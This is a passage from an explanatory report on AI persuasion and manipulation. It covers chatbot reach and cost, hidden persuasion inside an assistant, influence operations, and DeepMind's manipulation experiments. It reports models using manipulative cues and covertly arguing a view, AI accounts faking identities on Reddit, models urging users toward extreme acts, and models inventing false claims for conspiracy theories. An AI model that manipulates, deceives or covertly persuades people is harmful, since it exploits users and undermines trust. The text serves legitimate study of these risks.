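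Suppose the charity contacts 1,000,000 people, 1% of them have a conversation, and the conversation makes them 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign, as in the second petition experiment. The charity gains 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.197 = 1,970 signatures. If all 1,000,000 people instead saw an advertisement that made them an assumed 0.5 points more likely to sign, the charity would gain 1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000 signatures. The advertisement would produce more signatures even though the conversation has nearly forty times as much effect on each person who has it.

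| Share who have a conversation | Extra signatures from the chatbot | Extra signatures from the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 985 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 1,970 | 5,000 |
| 1.7% | 3,349 | 5,000 |
| 2.5% | 4,925 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 9,850 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 19,700 | 5,000 |

The chatbot has a larger overall effect than the advertisement if more than about 2.5% of people (0.5 ÷ 19.7) are willing to talk to it. The few real-world figures are lower. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 8,253 people saw an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 to talk with a chatbot. Only 102 typed anything to it, and 73 (about 0.9%) typed at least two messages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that when one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections had a chatbot text voters, 1.7% replied.

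The threshold depends on the assumed effect of the advertisement. If the advertisement raised the signing rate by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.5, it would gain only 500 signatures, and the chatbot would need only 0.25% of people to talk to it. The formula also assumes that people who choose to talk respond like participants in a paid study. People who choose to talk probably care more about pigs than average, which could make the chatbot more effective, since the petition conversations worked mostly on people who already agreed. But some of them would have signed anyway.

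### Exposure and persuasiveness

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin argues that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. For example, a post that reaches 100,000 people and makes them 0.5 percentage points more likely to sign gains 500 signatures. A post that is five times as persuasive but reaches only 1,000 people gains 25.

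This fits experiments on posts and advertisements, in which emotional appeals beat factual ones by only about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. Rewriting a post to be more emotional is therefore unlikely to make up for a small audience. The argument is less secure when the persuader changes the format as well as the wording. In the worked example, the conversation is nearly forty times as effective per person as the advertisement. The advertisement still has the larger total effect because it reaches a hundred times as many people, but a somewhat higher engagement rate would put the conversation ahead.

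Exposure and persuasiveness also affect each other, because people share some messages more than others. In the 63-country climate study by Vlasceanu and colleagues, alarming information prompted the most sharing. If a photograph of the sow persuaded each reader no better than a page of figures, but sharing gave it three times the audience, it would gain three times the signatures. Emotion may therefore help a campaign more by spreading its message than by changing what each reader does. This applies to posts and videos, since people don't usually forward their conversations with a chatbot.

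### What it costs to persuade one person

A charity with a fixed budget also needs to know the cost of each extra signature, which is the cost of reaching one person divided by the change in that person's probability of acting. Chen and colleagues calculated the equivalent cost for political persuasion. They defined a "persuaded voter" as someone who supported a policy five weeks later and otherwise wouldn't have. This outcome is an attitude, although they also call it a vote.

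In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, people either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. Both raised support for the policy by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks. The researchers used the five-week figure for their estimates.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
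|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, with an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, with an advertisement on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, with a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the researchers assumed that a real advertisement would have 1% of the video's effect in the experiment, while a real chatbot would have 100% of its experimental effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they consulted. The experts' median estimate was 14%, which would give the advertisement an effect of 0.7 points and a cost of about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers also used a price of $50 per 1,000 views, which campaign professionals had given them for the 2024 election. Google's own range was $2.70 to $8.10, and at those prices the advertisement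 would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even under the 1% assumption.

Applying the 14% to the chatbot too would raise its cost to about $340–$530. This adjustment is probably too large, because someone typing replies is paying attention, while someone waiting for a video to start may not be. Newer models are also more persuasive than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a newer model with twice the lasting effect would only halve the cost, so the advertisement would still be much cheaper if it kept 14% of its effect. The claim that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply is therefore weak.

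Chen and colleagues also estimated how many voters each method could persuade at scale. The survey panel had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to persuade 5,500 voters. A YouTube campaign could reach 42 million people in a month and persuade 21,000. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million people would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters. On these assumptions, YouTube would persuade roughly 500 voters per million people reached, only slightly more than Meta's 440. With the experts' median estimate, however, YouTube would persuade 7,000 per million.

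### Persuasion inside an assistant people already use

A company that runs a popular assistant doesn't have to recruit people to persuade, because they already use it for tasks like planning a trip or fixing a spreadsheet. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested whether such an assistant could change its users' political views. 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to an assistant the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary version, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

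The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as if it were a vote, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could easily be zero.

Low exposure explains only part of the difference. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the participants had encountered an argument about it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, which raised the share to 60%. But even among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income compared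 with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the topic encountered more arguments, but they weren't persuaded more.

Timing accounts for some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but participants might have read a hidden argument weeks before its effect was measured. Among people who'd had an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before measurement, the estimated effect on those who received it was 0.14. That estimate is rough because the researchers chose the group afterwards, and its members may differ from other users.

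Hidden persuasion also has a commercial downside. People who used the persuasive version rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company could make its assistant argue harder, but more users would probably notice.

An effect of 1 percentage point would still matter if an assistant had enough users, since it would amount to 100,000 people out of 10 million. The experiment may overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views. It may also understate what a determined company could do, since the researchers told the model to be discreet and didn't train it to persuade.

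### Campaigns, influence operations and fraud

Political campaigns already use AI on a large scale, at least to make advertisements. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 political advertisements generated or enhanced with AI by early September. The reported spending rose to $137 million in October (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*) and $187 million after the election (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Deck adds that this was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, partly because the 2024 total was only about $60,000.

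These figures measure what campaigns paid to promote the advertisements. They indicate reach only roughly, because the same money buys different numbers of viewers in different places, and they don't measure the advertisements' effect on those viewers. They also have little bearing on chatbots, because viewers can't argue with an advertisement, whether a person or AI made it. Rogelberg reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, but this describes the videos produced rather than their effect.

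Chatbots that text voters are closer to what the experiments tested. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that can talk with thousands of voters at once and record what each wants from politicians, but 1.7% of the voters contacted replied. Tadepalli adds that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 2 or 3 in every 1,000 voters contacted, though they stayed far longer than people did in the petition experiments. Nobody appears to have measured how the conversations affected their votes. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns were using the bots to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

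Governments and their supporters also use AI in influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway the public while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI reports on operations it has caught using its models. None of the five in its first report, from 2024, scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. According to Tadepalli, many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

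Other figures on influence operations mostly measure output. Wang's *Generative Propaganda Explained* cites reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau detected more than 500,000 AI-generated or manipulated posts linked to China in early 2025. The count doesn't measure how many people read them. Dolan's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (2025) describes a Russian-backed website that published much more after adopting AI, while its articles remained as credible and persuasive as before. Those judgements are about individual articles and don't show that the site changed public opinion.

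The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI content rather than from the persuasiveness of each message. But more posts may not bring more readers, because people have limited time to read and half a million posts may mostly compete with one another. Many coordinated accounts could still persuade people by making an opinion look common, since people are influenced by what they think others do.

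Fraud is different because a scammer needs very few successes. If a scammer contacts a million people and one in 10,000 loses $10,000, the scammer makes $1 million from 100 victims. A political campaign would consider the same success rate a failure. In 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other people were AI-generated imitations of colleagues. The deception relied on false identities, and not necessarily on an emotional appeal. Total fraud losses also reflect what people did, but they include money that scammers would have taken without AI.

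### The dispute over missing effects

If AI persuades better than professional canvassers, its effects might be visible outside experiments. Tadepalli looked for signs in politics and on social media and found none. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90% of the AI advertising in the midterms, yet Republicans lost badly, and campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements weren't very effective. If AI had persuaded voters late in the race, Republicans should also have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

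Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a milder conclusion, placing AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional. The experiments suggest a higher level, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world, with some notable exceptions. Linch bases this judgement on a general impression and says it is uncertain. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but expects several bottlenecks to limit AI's influence, since it is difficult to get people's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold.

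The election results are weaker evidence than they look. If an advertisement persuaded voters before a pollster called, their answers would already reflect the change, so the advertisement could have worked without causing any gap between the polls and the result. Polls can also be wrong for other reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will vote. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, because there was no control group.

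Small effects are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 51%, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two randomly assigned groups. An election has no such comparison groups. If half of all voters had a conversation that made them 20 points more likely to support one party, its vote would rise by a noticeable 10 points. If only 1% had that conversation, the rise would be 0.2 points and would go unnoticed.

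Persuasive AI could also be used secretly. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The forum's users didn't know about the experiment until it was over. The accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. Ethical rules normally prevent researchers from testing lies like these, which play on people's sympathy. Contractors for OpenAI had placed arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile, but the two figures aren't comparable because the contractors only rated the quality of the arguments.

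Developers' reports can miss such activity because they cover only detected operations that used the developer's own models. TechLetters' *AI propaganda factories* points out that anyone can download a small model and run it on their own machine, where no company can see what it writes. Still, reaching a large audience is harder to hide than running the model. The Reddit accounts also had an unusual advantage because people on that forum had asked to hear opposing arguments.

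Slow adoption probably explains the lack of observed effects better than secrecy does. Campaigns spent almost nothing on AI advertisements in 2024, text-message bots were still an experiment in 2026, and much of the best evidence for AI's lead over professionals also dates from 2026. The midterms are therefore a poor guide to what campaigns will achieve with practice. The lack of observed effects is good evidence that AI has not yet changed public opinion dramatically, but it does little to rule out effects of a point or less.

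### What could change engagement

Engagement would rise if people asked an assistant about the subject themselves, but at present they seldom do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* cites figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and that about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. The share of people who had such conversations could be much larger. If the topic were spread evenly, someone who had 100 conversations during a campaign would have about a 40% chance of discussing the election at least once. But people who follow politics probably account for most of these conversations, and their opinions are harder to change.

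A companion app with a million regular users could reach them without paying for conversations. Voice might also bring in people who won't type for ten minutes. Most large persuasion experiments used text, so it's unclear whether spoken conversations would persuade people more or would only be easier to start, and they could also be easier to end.

Distrust of AI could keep people from starting a conversation with a chatbot, but it may not make them harder to persuade once they have. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking with a person. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a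 machine. Chen and colleagues found no such difference on immigration, where a chatbot that called itself human was as persuasive as one that called itself an AI. People may give way more easily on exercise than on a political question they care about.

Rival persuaders would reduce the effect on elections. If two parties have equally good chatbots, their effects roughly cancel out when they reach equally many voters, and otherwise the party that reaches more has the advantage. Donations don't cancel out this way, because money given to one charity doesn't reduce what another has already received. But if every charity had a chatbot, people would probably ignore more of them, and each charity would gain less.

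Persuasion costs more when people can't act straight away, because its effect fades. In the comparison with human experts, most of AI's effect on opinions had worn off five to ten months later, so a campaign that talked with voters in spring would have to find them again in autumn and pay for a second conversation.

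## How to measure emotional influence by AI

Testing whether a chatbot persuades people is easier than testing whether emotion made it more persuasive. For example, a conversation may raise the share of people who sign a petition by 20 percentage points, with emotion accounting for only 3 or 4 of those points. An experiment can easily detect the full increase and still miss the part due to emotion.

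### What a sound test needs

Suppose a charity wants to know whether its chatbot should describe the misery of a caged sow. It would randomly assign people to a vivid or a neutral version of the chatbot, and check that the vivid version aroused more pity.

For this check, the charity has to compare the two assigned groups, rather than people who felt a lot of pity with people who felt little, because those who already care about pigs would probably feel more pity and also sign more often. Asking about feelings is safest after people have had the chance to sign, since a question about guilt may make them feel guilty or reveal the purpose of the study.

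Studies should measure whether people act, because changes in opinion hardly predicted signatures in the petition experiments. For at least some participants, they should measure this after a delay. The charity could send half of the participants the link a day later to see whether the pity lasts overnight. For monthly donations, it would have to count who was still giving months later.

Finally, the emotional and factual prompts should go through the same number of drafts and the same pilot testing. If the charity's staff write twenty emotional prompts and compare the best one with their only factual prompt, the result will partly reflect the extra effort they put into the emotional prompts. The test should also cover several causes, because a result for one petition may not apply to others. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues met many of these conditions, but they didn't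 include a delay.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the largest study of manipulation by a language model. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers measured the model's efficacy, meaning how far it changed what people believed and did, separately from its propensity, meaning how often it used manipulative techniques.

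About a third of the participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked with a model that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone. The rest read cards that also favoured one side, so the study measures how much more a conversation influences people than one-sided reading material does. The full effect of the conversation may be larger.

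Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the model tried to persuade them. Those who started on the side opposite the model's counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started neutral or on the model's side counted if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Participants then had two chances to act. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a civic organisation. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to talk to a financial adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their chosen division, believing this could double or halve the bonus. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could ask to consult a health adviser or give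 up part of their bonus for a trial pack. Participants learned only at the end that the organisations, funds and supplements were invented.

The percentages below follow from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model with manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view grew stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
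| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: view grew stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for advice | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: view grew stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for advice | 20% | 21% | 21% |
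| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had the most effect in finance. In public policy, it raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 5 to 7 percentage points, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, it had no detectable effect on either action, and the model without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics made the model less engaging, and participants rated it as more repetitive on those topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

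Some of the acts are hard to interpret. People in the finance experiments staked their bonus on their own final choice, whichever fund that was, so the increase may mean that the conversation made them more confident, not that they were following the model's advice. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, so additional signatures for the model's side could have come from converts or from existing supporters who became more willing to act.

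All twelve outcomes differed between at least two countries. Indian participants differed from UK or US participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit both in principle and with money, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. However, these comparisons combined all three groups, including people who had only read cards, so they cannot show that the model influenced Indian participants more. The policies, funds and bonuses also varied by country.

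### Whether manipulative cues had larger effects

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model look for eight manipulative cues in each reply: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, blaming or disparaging another group, raising doubts about the people and institutions around someone, and raising doubts about that person's own perception. They counted cues only in the policy experiments, because they had validated the judging model only on that subject.

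With manipulative instructions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% without. Yet the two versions had almost the same effect on policy opinions, signatures and donations, with no detectable gain from the more frequent cues. Across all three subjects, the instructions made a statistically reliable difference to three of the twelve outcomes, all of them beliefs about finance or health. It is unclear whether manipulation caused those differences, because in health, for instance, participants also rated the model with manipulative instructions as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8).

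People changed their beliefs and behaviour less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. They changed their beliefs more when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The study also tested many correlations without adjusting for how many it tested, which makes chance findings more likely.

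The study provides less evidence about emotional appeals in general. Its definition of an appeal to fear covers only exaggerated or invented dangers, so an honest warning about a real danger wouldn't count. Afterwards, participants answered questions about whether the model was helpful or enjoyable, but not about whether it had made them feel afraid or guilty. They also acted straight after the conversation, so the results don't show how long any effect lasted.

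### How many participants a comparison needs

In the policy experiments, the model with manipulative instructions got 1.6 percentage points more people to sign than the model without them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.4 to 5.5 points, so the instructions might have done nothing or might have added 5 points. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to compare two strategies:

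n per group = 2 × 7.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who act, averaged over the two groups, and d is the gap between the groups that researchers want to be able to detect. p(1 − p) measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies from person to person, and the 2 appears because both groups contribute chance variation. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the usual standard for statistical significance and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of meeting it if the true gap is d.

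If about 40% of people sign and the true gap between groups is 4 percentage points, each group needs about 2,350 people (2 × 7.84 × 0.24 / 0.0016). Detecting a gap half that size takes four times as many people.

| Gap between the strategies | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 pp | 376 |
| 6 pp | 1,045 |
| 4 pp | 2,352 |
| 2 pp | 9,408 |

With 1,000 people per group, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more. The second petition experiment had roughly that many people for each strategy. If its emotional strategy was truly 4 points better than issue information, the experiment had only about a 45% chance of finding a significant difference. A significant result would also have overstated the difference, because with groups of that size an observed gap must be at least 4.3 points to be significant.

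Comparing eight strategies with one another takes 28 pairwise comparisons, and strictly correcting for that many roughly doubles the number of people needed to detect a 4-point gap, to about 4,700 per group. Measuring the effect after a delay also requires more people. If the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2 before the follow-up, about 9,400 people per group have to come back. If a third of participants drop out, researchers would have to recruit about 14,100 per group.

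Small samples can also make a safety test look more reassuring than it should. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a pre-release test with 610 people. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company found no significant difference in efficacy. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the test was too small to find one. They think the newer model is probably more effective, because the estimated odds of people changing sides had more than doubled. That is a fair reading of the estimate, but the wide intervals are also consistent with no improvement. Even if 421 people talked with each model, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 percentage points or more on an outcome near 40%.

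Google DeepMind uses such tests when it decides whether a model is safe to release. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a largest odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief compared with a non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20 people in 100 would have changed their belief anyway, that ratio would raise the number to 47. The company says this was below its alert threshold, but the card doesn't give the threshold or a confidence interval.

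### Cheaper measures

Recruiting thousands of people for every new model is slow and expensive, so researchers often analyse the text or use simulated listeners instead. A program can label emotional language in millions of messages at almost no cost, but the labels have been poor predictors of persuasion. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score persuasive messages for logic, emotion and authority. Emotion scores had no clear relationship with how far people's beliefs moved, either in 32 conversations from the study itself or in 750 earlier debates. But in a separate analysis, people whose beliefs moved a lot had tended to receive more emotional messages. These results are correlational, so the labels are better suited to checking whether a model followed an instruction to be emotional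 than to predicting whether it will persuade anyone.

Judges can also rate how persuasive a text seems. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) prompted models to write persuasive text at a specified intensity, then had another model estimate the intensity from the text. On a 100-point scale, the estimates were right at most 2% of the time, hardly better than chance, and certain values, such as 85, appeared far too often. Predicting real changes in belief is a more relevant test. When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o whole conversations, its predictions correlated at about 0.46 with the changes people reported. Such predictions could help a developer discard weak drafts, but they leave roughly four-fifths of the variation unexplained, and the study measured changes in opinion rather than action.

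Simulated listeners, which are language models playing the part of a person, can hold thousands of conversations overnight, but ordinary ones don't respond much like people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues had another model rate how human listeners seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, and an ordinary simulated listener scored about 65. The researchers then built a listener that keeps a running probability for the claim under discussion and for a few related beliefs. It splits each message into separate points and adjusts the probabilities after each one, and it scored 81. A listener that seems human to a judge may still fail to predict who will sign a petition, and the choice of simulated listener changed which models ranked as most persuasive.

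A simulated listener can also change how the persuader behaves. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, when Gemini 3 Pro had manipulative instructions, 64.5% of its replies to simulated users contained manipulative cues, about twice the share with real participants. Part of the difference may be due to harsher instructions, which the researchers could use because the users weren't real. In the game designed by Moore, Cooper and colleagues, o3 did far worse against a program than against people when it wasn't told what the listener wanted. Testing it only on the program would have badly underestimated how well it persuades people.

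Other tests measure whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion at all. In a 2025 study, Kowal and colleagues gave models 600 topics, from harmless opinions to terrorism and mass murder, and told them to persuade a simulated user. Another model labelled each reply as an attempt, a refusal or neither. In a check that left out refusals, its labels matched the majority verdict of three researchers 84% of the time. GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with extremely harmful acts, but tried to persuade the user to commit such acts in 59 of 100 cases.

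The 2026 follow-up found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never made such attempts. Gemini 3 Pro made them in about 90% of cases when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length, so a single figure for a model can be misleading. A rate near zero is useful evidence because a model that makes no attempts can't persuade anyone. But it applies only to the model as released, since GPT-4o's refusals almost disappeared when Kowal and colleagues retrained it to remove its safeguards. A high rate doesn't predict how many people the model would persuade, just as frequent cues didn't predict larger effects in the policy experiments.

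### What short attitude trials miss

Even experiments with real people may measure too little. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticise the standard design, which records opinions just before and just after a conversation. They argue that it treats a chatbot as a fixed message, although every conversation develops differently, and ignores what people think they are talking to.

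Wardle and colleagues draw their evidence from transcripts of an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because they thought the chatbot was naive. One told the chatbot that it accepts "anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Similar impressions could strongly affect how people respond to emotional appeals. An expression of sympathy might comfort someone who thinks of the chatbot as a friend and irritate someone who thinks it is reciting a company script. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to ask participants beforehand what they think of the chatbot, read the transcripts and follow people for longer.

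A randomised trial gives a sound estimate of the average effect of talking with the chatbot being tested, even though every conversation is different. Wardle and colleagues accept that such trials are essential. Their stronger objection is that an average can hide differences in how people respond. If 60 people in 100 move 10 points towards the chatbot's position, 20 move 10 points away and 20 don't move, the average is a gain of 4 points. People running a campaign to correct a dangerous belief would want to know about the 20 whose belief grew stronger.

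Measuring opinions throughout a conversation can reveal changes that a single rating at the end would miss. Moore, Goodman and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message. About half hardly changed their opinion, while the rest changed theirs a lot early in the conversation and then partly changed back. But asking this often may also make people more consistent, or more aware that someone is trying to change their opinion.

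### Harmful requests and deployed systems

The most worrying kinds of persuasion are the hardest to test. Researchers can't have a chatbot try to radicalise volunteers or talk them out of medical treatment. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small sums and invented products, and afterwards showed participants a video explaining what had happened. Someone who stakes £1 on a fund after talking with a chatbot might never invest their savings in it. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a summary of the study, King (2026) says that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test persuasion about deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and AI agents.

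One partial solution is to test a harmful tactic on a harmless request. For example, researchers could study whether guilt gets people to book a vaccination. The result might not hold for dangerous requests, which people may resist more strongly, and researchers would still need to justify making participants feel guilty.

Monitoring chatbots already in use would provide evidence about real requests, conversations that last for months, and users in distress, whom researchers can't easily recruit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists monitoring after launch among its safeguards. A developer could run an automatic judge over a sample of conversations to estimate how often its model uses guilt or false urgency without being asked.

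Such a judge would produce many false alarms if manipulation were rare. Suppose 100 replies in 100,000 are manipulative, and the judge catches 94 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 1,090 replies, more than 90% of them harmless. People would have to read the flagged conversations to find the real cases, which raises the privacy problem Wardle and colleagues describe, because transcripts often contain personal disclosures.

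Monitoring can measure propensity this way, but not efficacy. A company's records may show that a user stayed or bought a subscription after a guilt-inducing message, but not what the user would have done without it. They also usually don't cover donations or votes elsewhere. To measure the effect, the company could ask users for consent and randomly give some of them a version that makes fewer emotional appeals, then compare how many in each group pay, cancel or complain. This would be easier to justify than Facebook's secret experiment on its users' emotions, because users would have agreed to it and the change would reduce emotional pressure on them.

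## How such influence can be limited

If a company reads its chatbot's conversations and finds that the chatbot makes users feel guilty, it can retrain the model, redesign the app or warn users about the tactic. Governments can require such changes or punish companies for the harm they cause. Researchers have tested a few of these measures in large experiments, mostly on opinions about politics and conspiracy theories. Much less evidence exists on how well the others limit emotional influence, and most of the laws are new.

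### Telling a model to be accurate

The simplest way to limit such influence is to add a sentence to the model's instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model told to argue either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The researchers allowed the model to make things up in three of the experiments and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the other.

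The table shows what happened when the researchers told the model to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points out of 100) | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
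| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, the accuracy instruction cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. The instruction didn't clearly weaken its arguments against a theory, which lowered belief by 11.0 points with the instruction and 12.9 without it. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory accurately, it didn't promote the theory, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's effect. The researchers recruited a separate group for each version of GPT-4o, so this comparison isn't randomised, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

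Ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards. GPT-5.2 usually didn't, even when allowed to invent evidence. It argued against the theory in 63% of conversations, refused in 16% and complied in 21%. Three other leading models in the same experiment usually complied. A capable model can evidently resist instructions to promote conspiracy theories, but only if its developer has trained it to.

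### True statements that exploit feelings

A model that follows a rule to make only accurate claims can still mislead people, because they draw conclusions from the whole conversation. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 11.5 points with ordinary GPT-4o and by 5.1 points with the version told to be accurate. The model apparently selected suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them.

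Emotional appeals are even harder for a rule against false claims to catch, because many of them make no factual claim. "Don't you care what happens to her?" is a question and "Please don't go" is a request, so neither can be false. A chatbot collecting signatures against pig cages might learn that a reader has recently lost a child, and then accurately describe how a sow behaves when the farmer takes her piglets away. The description may even be relevant to the petition, but it is wrong to use the reader's grief this way, and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

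Requiring a model to be accurate would prevent some emotional manipulation, such as invented deadlines, exaggerated dangers and made-up victims. It might also stop a companion app from claiming to be lonely, if the developer is confident that the app has no feelings. To prevent other emotional manipulation, developers also need rules about how the model treats people.

### Developers' rules of conduct

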